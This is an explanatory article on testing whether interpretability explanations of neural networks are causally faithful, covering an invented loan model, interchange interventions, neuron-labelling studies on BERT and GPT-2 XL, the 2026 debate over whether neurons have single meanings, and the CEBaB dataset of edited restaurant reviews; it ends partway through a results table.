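# Causal faithfulness of model explanations: testing interpretations by intervention

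## What it means for an explanation to be causally faithful

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Interpretability research tries to explain those steps in terms a person can follow, for example that one part of the network detects dates and another copies a name from earlier in the sentence. Such an explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes what produces the network's behaviour and how. An explanation can fit everything a network does on ordinary inputs and still be wrong about the cause, so researchers test explanations by intervention. They change an input or an internal value, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the output is what the explanation predicts.

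An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that part of a network produces for a given input, and a neuron is a single position in such a vector. Networks compute in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

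### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A system that has learned to imitate human-written justifications will produce plausible ones, but they may not describe anything the model did. Confusing the two properties can do real damage, for example when a judge takes the explanation given with a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

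Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the model more when it is right, and so do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

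They also argued against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They called instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. They left open what a model's "reasoning process" is, and found that researchers had mostly addressed this question with ad hoc tests that varied from paper to paper. The causal approach defines the process as the chain of causes between input and output, which researchers study by changing things along the chain.

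### An invented loan model

An explanation can fit the data without identifying the cause, even when the network is small enough to write on one line. For example, an invented model approves or refuses loans. It receives two facts about each applicant: *a* is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and *z* is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) copy these facts. The output *y* is 1 for approval.

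h1 = *a*, h2 = *z*, *y* = h2

Among natural inputs, meaning the bank's actual applicants, income and postcode agree 98% of the time. Suppose also that half of the applicants have a high income and that the mismatches are split equally between the two directions.

Suppose someone proposes the explanation "it decides by income". This is false, since income feeds into h1, which has no effect on the decision. Yet the explanation predicts the model's decision correctly for 98% of applicants, because income and postcode are closely correlated among the bank's customers. An auditor who checks 50 random applicants has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no disagreement. It takes 149 applicants to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the auditor might well dismiss one miss in 149 as minor. But if the auditor makes up applicants instead, setting *a* and *z* independently and evenly, the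 explanation is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Sometimes, unlike in the loan example, the mismatches never appear, however long an auditor waits. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. More of the original pictures would not have exposed this, because they never contain the combinations that separate shape from hue.

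### A network as a structural causal model

The loan model's equations already form a structural causal model (SCM). *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines an SCM as a set of background variables that come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, a set of variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes. In the loan model, the applicant's *a* and *z* come from outside, while h1, h2 and *y* each have an equation. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. The notation do(h2 := 0) means that h2 equals 0 for every applicant, whatever their postcode, and that every other equation stays the same.

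A researcher studying a trained network has all of its equations, and can read any activation exactly and set it to any value. Doctors and economists rarely know the equations of the systems they study, and can alter few of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, and that no brain, economy or weather system can be measured and manipulated this precisely.

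Interpretability is needed when a model's full set of equations is too large for a person to read. The loan model's equation fits on one line and is itself the explanation, whereas a large language model consists of billions of multiplications and additions. A person who has them all can compute the model's output for a given prompt, but cannot see from them what principle the model follows or how it will treat a new kind of prompt. A readable explanation has to be a far smaller causal model, with variables such as "income". Many such models could be proposed, and most of them are wrong, including some that fit the natural data very well.

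### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one learns about *y* from seeing *x*, written P(*y* | *x*). Intervention concerns what happens to *y* if one sets *x*, written P(*y* | do(*x*)). A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. It is the probability that *y* would have followed had *x* occurred instead, given that *x′* and *y′* were observed, written P(*y*ₓ | *x′*, *y′*). One can ask all three questions about the same hidden unit in the loan model and get three different answers.

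| Level | Question about h1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Among applicants with h1 = 1, what share gets approval? | 98% |
| Intervention | If somebody sets h1 to 1 for every applicant, what share gets approval? | 50% |
| Counterfactual | An applicant had h1 = 0 and the model refused the loan. How probable was approval had h1 been 1? | 0% |

The second answer is 50% because half of the applicants live in a favoured postcode and the model ignores h1. The third is zero because the model refuses applicants only when they live outside a favoured postcode, so changing h1 does not reverse a refusal.

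An association can have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were. The doctors in the example prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps people with that resistance and harms everyone else.

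Their main result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, concerns how often data from one level can settle questions at the next. A level "collapses" into a lower one, for a given SCM, if every other SCM that agrees with it at the lower level must also agree with it at the higher. Lower-level data then answer every higher-level question. The theorem states that collapse almost never happens. If one drew an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero. The result is stronger between association and intervention. For every SCM, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but gives different answers about some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, likewise find that the observational distribution never fixes all the interventional ones without further assumptions.

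The loan model is a simple example. An auditor who has only records of incomes and decisions cannot distinguish it from a model that follows income and errs at random 2% of the time. The two models would produce identical records, however long, but would respond quite differently if somebody changed an applicant's income. An auditor who also has the postcodes, and an assurance that nothing else enters the decision, can use the mismatched applicants to tell the models apart. But that test depends partly on the assurance, which is knowledge about the mechanism that the records alone do not supply.

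Counterfactuals are harder to test in medicine than in networks. As Pearl notes, nobody can rerun an experiment on patients who received a drug to see how they would have fared without it, but a network can be run on the same input repeatedly. With the input fixed and random sampling of output words turned off, the network is deterministic, and Ibeling and Icard point out that in fully deterministic SCMs the interventional facts do determine the counterfactual ones. The counterfactual question about the loan applicant in the table can therefore be answered by running the network once more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the three levels to sort interpretability methods by the evidence each can supply.

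### Intervening on the inside of a network

Ablation, the bluntest of the standard interventions, removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on an unrelated input. If the auditor sets h1 to zero in the loan model, no decision changes, but setting h2 to zero makes the model refuse everybody.

That first result is less obvious than it looks, because a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, would predict income from h1 without error. Information is encoded in an activation if one can read it there, and used if changing it there changes the output. In the loan model, income is encoded in h1 but not used there.

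In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed that, in real models too, the neurons that best predict an attribute are not always the ones that most affect the model's output. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model, which represents each word in each layer by the activations of 768 neurons. They used three methods to rank these neurons by their importance for a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender. They then tested how well a probe could predict the attribute from the top neurons in each ranking, and how altering those neurons changed the model's predicted word. A simple ranking by differences in average activation usually did worse than the other two on the probing test. It usually did better on the intervention test, changing the intended attribute more often and with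 fewer neurons.

The same experiments show that a model can use neurons even when zeroing them has little effect. In most of their set-ups, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. For Spanish gender, zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons in that layer gave an error rate of 1%, and none of the errors was the right word in the other gender. When they instead shifted the same 50 neurons towards their average values for the other gender, the error rate was 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the other gender.

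This can happen when a model has spare copies of the same information. Suppose the loan model had a third unit, h3 = *z*, and approved anyone for whom h2 or h3 was 1. Zeroing h2 alone would change no decision, because h3 would still encode the postcode. Yet setting h2 to 1 for an applicant from the wrong postcode would turn a refusal into an approval. The replacement value matters too. In the original loan model, setting h2 to its average of 0.5 makes the output 0.5, which is neither an approval nor a refusal and never occurs in the unaltered model.

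Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same model. Suppose one applicant has a high income and a favoured postcode, and another has neither. The auditor runs the model on the first applicant but replaces h1 with its value from the second applicant's run, and the model still approves. Replacing h2 in the same way produces a refusal. The auditor now knows which unit matters for this pair, but has not yet tested any account of what that unit represents.

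An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the researcher compares the result with what the explanation predicts for the same swap. In the procedure described in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the researcher runs the model on a source input and records the activation of interest, then runs the model on a base input with that activation held at the recorded value. If the proposed explanation is that the model decides by income and that the activation h1 holds the income, swapping h1 should make the decision follow the source applicant's income. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the swap gives the output that the explanation predicts. Geiger and colleagues use it to measure how closely a network matches a simpler causal model, a relation they call causal abstraction.

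The claim about h1 does no better than chance. After the swap, the model still follows the base applicant's postcode, which matches the source applicant's income half of the time. A defender of the income explanation could reply that income might be encoded in h2 instead.

| Explanation | IIA, pairs of natural applicants | IIA, *a* and *z* set independently and evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Decides by income, held in h1 | 50% | 50% |
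| Decides by income, held in h2 | 98% | 50% |
| Decides by postcode, held in h2 | 100% | 100% |

On natural applicants, the revised claim scores 98%, the same as the original explanation did before any intervention inside the network. The swap does move the cause of the decision from one run to the other, but that cause is the source applicant's postcode, which nearly always matches their income among natural applicants. The auditor therefore has to choose the source inputs as carefully as the unit to swap. If the auditor keeps only source applicants whose income and postcode differ, the claim that h2 holds income scores zero.

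## Neuron descriptions written from natural text: BERT and GPT-2 XL

Some explanations of a neural network are short captions for single neurons, such as "song titles" or "days of the week". To write one, a researcher usually runs the model on a large body of text, finds the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and looks for something they share. Because the method uses only natural inputs, the caption depends on which text the researcher happened to use.

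### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this method to BERT with 624,712 sentences from four corpora. The corpora were questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input. The researchers used the marker's activations in the final layer, a vector of 768 numbers, to represent the sentence. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and ranked the sentences in each corpus by that neuron's activation.

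The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a different label in each corpus, although the model was the same, and each label fitted its own sentences well. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests "song titles". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

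To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked at each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

| Content of the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
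|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random ones. A typical pattern covered about seven of the ten top sentences, compared with five in the random sets where they found one. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct ones. Annotators also found patterns as readily for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of 768 neurons, as for single neurons. No one would propose such a mixture as a working part of BERT, so the fact that neuron 221 is easy to label is not evidence that it is one.

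### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's activations and the annotators. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space of sentence vectors, and a linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

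This explains why the patterns differ but not why they exist, which the researchers attribute to what they call local semantic coherence. BERT places sentences on similar topics close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. To test this, they compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another with how similar those sentences were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions that annotators had found meaningful (an average score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are small, so the test supports the idea but doesn't show how much of the illusion local semantic coherence accounts for.

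Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. A few outlying sentences also appeared repeatedly. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded them.

Some directions in BERT do have the same meaning across very different kinds of text. The researchers took 915 words and word pieces that were common in all four corpora, split the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Five bands can be ordered by word frequency in 120 ways, two of which are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady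 trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce. The ten sentences that most activate a neuron are a poor way to find out what it tracks, because they will usually have other things in common too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. In their study, additional natural text was enough to refute the label "song titles", but it could not have confirmed a label, since a fifth corpus might refute it. Because they changed nothing inside BERT, their results do not show whether or how neuron 221 contributes to BERT's predictions.

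### GPT-4 as annotator

People can label a few dozen neurons by hand, but a language model has hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. These neurons are in the model's MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately.

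For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages split into tokens (words or pieces of words), with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 then used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between these simulated activations and the real ones. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

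According to AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), a repost of OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and even GPT-4 did worse than human writers. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions in response. About 1,700 neurons (about 0.6%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that, in GPT-4's judgement, the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

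### How a wrong description can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show a weakness in how the score's test passages are chosen. The score uses ten passages, five that contain the neuron's highest activations and five picked at random from the corpus. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. The five top passages were chosen because they contain "2000", so catching the mistake depends almost entirely on the five random ones.

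If 0.1% of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the simulated activations can match the real ones on every token, which gives the wrong description a perfect score. A random sample would need about 3,000 passages to have a 95% chance of including "2001".

Testing a description on the words it covers avoids this problem. Half of the test sentences for "the years 2000 and 2001" would then contain "2001", and the neuron would not activate on any of them, which would make the mistake obvious.

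### Testing 300 of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on 300 neurons drawn at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that it covers and write a sentence around each one. They used these sentences to find false positives, where the neuron does not fire on text that the description covers. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. They checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and left out those that were wrong or ambiguous.

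Even for the top 0.6% of GPT-4's descriptions, precision (the share of words covered by the description on which the neuron fired) was only 0.64, and recall (the share of the neuron's firings that the description covered) was only 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4 had found out something about these neurons.

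Among the 300 descriptions, GPT-4's own score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1). Because all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, this is little evidence of whether a description that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.2. But it does mean that the ratings would not help someone choose among the best-rated descriptions. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one.

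Some of the errors suggest a better description. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week", but it fired on them mostly when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues tested it with pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a pandemic having a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones, so GPT-4 had the right subject but was wrong to limit it to small changes. Among 100 descriptions with omissions, the researchers found at least six in which the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the description named. In most of the others, it also fired on things that were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of their own.

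Pooling 16 neurons with similar descriptions worked only slightly better than pooling 16 random neurons from the same layer. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations of neurons with similar descriptions, whether a word fell under the description. The probe's F1 was 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with 16, compared with 0.69 for the 16 random neurons.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the language of the descriptions. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the words "related to", and it is hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta or flour. It is also unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron fires on a question mark. Readers can't ask for clarification of these descriptions, or of the longer accounts that natural language autoencoders write of a model's internal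 states. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, which leaves no doubt about what an explanation predicts.

### Swapping neurons between two runs

Huang and colleagues added an intervention test to check whether the model uses what a neuron encodes. They treated a description such as "years" as a claim about what the neuron does for the model. They needed tasks in which the answer depends on the concept and GPT-2 XL always answers correctly, so that any change in the answer comes from the intervention. In their example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron held at the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in any way that affects this task.

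They chose six concepts, which together cover 27% of all the descriptions, and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of all descriptions | Example of a task | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
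| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

For each task, they filled the template with at least 30 different words and formed 256 random pairs of inputs. They swapped activations at the concept word in the first 24 layers and at the last word before the answer in later layers, because information reaches the last word only later in the computation.

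Since one neuron may have little influence by itself, they also swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, swapped the top K percent together, and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA@K) for values of K from 1 to 100. They compared these groups with others of the same size, chosen either at random or by correlation. The correlation method took the neurons that were most active on words belonging to the concept and least active on the other words in the test inputs.

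On most tasks, including those involving places and verb tenses, using GPT-4's descriptions to choose which GPT-2 XL neurons to change worked about as well as choosing them at random. The descriptions did better than random only for numbers, and even there they fell far short of choosing by correlation.

Swapping every neuron in an MLP layer did change the answer on all the tasks, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap several consecutive layers to get an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found these neurons by comparing activations on natural-looking text, without intervening, so observational data can help identify causes when it is analysed in the right way. However, the comparison with GPT-4 is not quite even, because the correlation method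 selected its neurons on the test inputs themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions without having seen any of the tasks.

### A wrong description or the wrong unit

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour. This limits what their intervention test can show about GPT-4's descriptions, because if no neuron can change the answer alone, every description of a single neuron fails the test, even a perfectly accurate one. The problem may be the decision to explain the model neuron by neuron. Huang and colleagues lean towards this view and suspect that concepts are spread across many neurons. In causal abstraction, the formal theory behind these swaps, the researcher chooses the unit of analysis.

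Two other things could hide a neuron's role. If the model has several copies of a piece of information, altering one may do nothing, as the spare postcode unit in the loan model showed. The swaps also test a stronger claim than most descriptions make, because both inputs in each pair contain a word that the description covers. A neuron that fires equally on every number fits the description "numbers" exactly, but its activation is the same for 2 miles as for 5 miles, so swapping it changes nothing. To pass, the neuron must encode which number appears. Testing the weaker claim would require swapping in the neuron's activation from a text without any numbers and checking whether the model stopped treating the input as a number.

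Even if both points hold, the descriptions are a poor guide to editing the model. The group test did not depend on single neurons, and groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed, while groups of the same size chosen by correlation worked.

Many researchers concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit and turned to the features of sparse autoencoders. These features also need descriptions, but the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish features that reflect something the network has learned from artefacts. Features taken from networks with random, untrained weights can score well, possibly because text has a structure of its own that even a random network largely preserves. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the same score for an untrained network, just as the labels for BERT's neurons were hard to interpret without those for random directions.

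The case against neurons has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Roughly, this means that explaining what a model is doing takes no more neurons than it would take features.

### The claim that most neurons have one meaning

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the GPT-4 study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a much stronger defence of neurons in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

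The best-known piece of that evidence is a neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. He argues that neurons typically acquire a family of related meanings during training. For example, one language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

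In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he estimates that about 90% do, and that another 7% have two related jobs. These figures refer to neuron "poles", which are a neuron's positive and negative activations considered separately.

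A sample of 500 is large enough to fix the 70% to within about four percentage points, but it is less clear what counts as one meaning. The 1.7% appears to match the roughly 5,200 neurons for which a short GPT-4 description captured more than half of the variation in activation, which is a different standard from judging that a neuron has one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, who admires the work, warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A broad enough description will fit almost any set of examples, so a V-shape label needs to predict new cases, including ones where the neuron does not fire. The reported examples partly meet this requirement, since the neuron fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face.

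These examples concern what makes a neuron fire, which Huang and colleagues tested observationally. Cammarata's broader view of neurons is causal. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares neurons to control flow in a computer program and writes that a neuron is "less about what it sees than about what it does". Testing that claim requires interventions, because a list of pictures on which a neuron fires cannot show what the neuron passes on or blocks.

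Cammarata and his colleagues published a technical companion in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They evaluate their descriptions by detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis, all of which they class as predicting how neurons fire. Their evidence for sparsity, however, comes from an intervention. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token, set the others to zero, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Their test model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

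This ablation shows that a small share of the neurons is enough to preserve most of the model's performance on any given token. It does not test whether the descriptions of those neurons are correct, since the result would be the same if every description were wrong. The figure also comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% loss each time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Explaining a prediction in the largest model therefore requires reading about twenty times as many neurons.

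Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts a readable account of some of what a neuron does can ever be guaranteed complete. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it fires together with another neuron. The recall of 0.50 in GPT-2 XL gives this doubt some support, since those descriptions were the best available at the time and still missed half of what activated their neurons.

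### Describing a neuron by its effects

A description could instead say what a neuron does to the model's output. A researcher can test such a description by turning the neuron up or switching it off and checking whether the output changes as described. Bills and colleagues had already experimented with scoring descriptions by ablation in 2023.

An MLP neuron is well suited to this treatment because its effect is simple. It adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read from and add to. Whatever activates the neuron, it can move the total only along a single line, in either direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neurons by this contribution and test their descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron they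 describe, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, adds the name "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is a puzzling mix of computer security and scripture. An automated description of when it fires doesn't include "John".

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, for instance when its activation changes sign. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they picked neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to steer models. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering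 methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap's experiments on factual knowledge are the most similar to the tasks on which changing a single neuron had never changed GPT-2 XL's answer. They, too, usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

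## Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time: testing explanations by changing inputs

Anyone who can run a model can change its input, even without access to its neurons. Suppose an explanation claims that a model gives a restaurant review four stars mainly because the reviewer liked the food. A tester can rewrite the review so that the food was bad, leave the rest unchanged, and see how far the predicted rating falls. Testers can also check the reasons a language model gives for its own answer by changing the question. But it is hard to change one thing in a text without changing others, and researchers disagree about what a changed input should look like.

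### A dataset of edited reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a collection of such rewrites to compare explanation methods. They paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable. The instructions for each edit were to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and hold everything else constant. For example, a worker might make the opinion of the food negative or remove it. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, meaning that the text contained no opinion on it, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

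In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the goal, but some edits changed more than the aspect. One pair in the dataset is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The labels differ only for ambiance, which is negative in the first and unknown in the second, yet the overall rating rises from one star to five. A model's response to this pair is therefore poor evidence about ambiance. Editors also followed the same instruction differently. Abraham and colleagues had 176 cases in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal, and in most of them the two ratings differed by at most one star.

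### Measuring the effect of a concept

The quantity that these edits measure comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a model *f* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0) in an input *x*, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)]

where E is the average over inputs. The effect depends on the process that produces the inputs as well as on the model, because "good food" may take one form in restaurant reviews and another in hotel reviews.

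An average does not explain the rating of any particular review, so Abraham and colleagues used a version for single cases, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). They estimated it as

ICaCE = *f*(edited review) − *f*(original review)

The model gives a probability for each of the five star ratings, so the effect of an edit is a list of five changes in probability. An explanation method has to estimate this list without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the estimated and measured effects, averaged over all pairs.

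One review in the dataset reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." An editor changed "average" to "above average", and the majority rating rose from two stars to three. The model outputs and the estimate below are invented.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 30% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 1.96 |
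| Edited review | 10% | 30% | 45% | 12% | 3% | 2.68 |
| Measured effect | −20 | −20 | +30 | +8 | +2 | +0.72 |
| Explanation's estimate | −25 | −25 | +5 | +25 | +20 | +1.40 |

The explanation correctly predicts a higher rating but puts the increase at almost twice its real size. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which give different values for this error. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, here √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.25² + 0.17² + 0.18²), or 0.36. The cosine distance compares only their directions, with 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones, and is 0.31. The third distance compares only the overall size of the two lists (0.42 and 0.48) and is just 0.06. It barely reflects the error because it doesn't account for which star ratings gained probability.

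### How the explanation methods ranked

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT and three other models to predict a review's star rating. When an edit changed the review's opinion of the food from negative to positive, BERT's prediction rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 by which people's ratings rose. For service, BERT's prediction rose by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98. A faithful explanation of BERT should put the effect of service at 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 better describes how diners judge restaurants.

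They then tested six published explanation methods against two baselines. One guessed at random. The other looked for a real review with the same four aspect labels as the edited text, and used the model's output on that review in place of its output on the edit. The table gives the errors for BERT (lower is better).

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
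| Random guess | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matched review | Uses a real review with the same aspect labels as the edit | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
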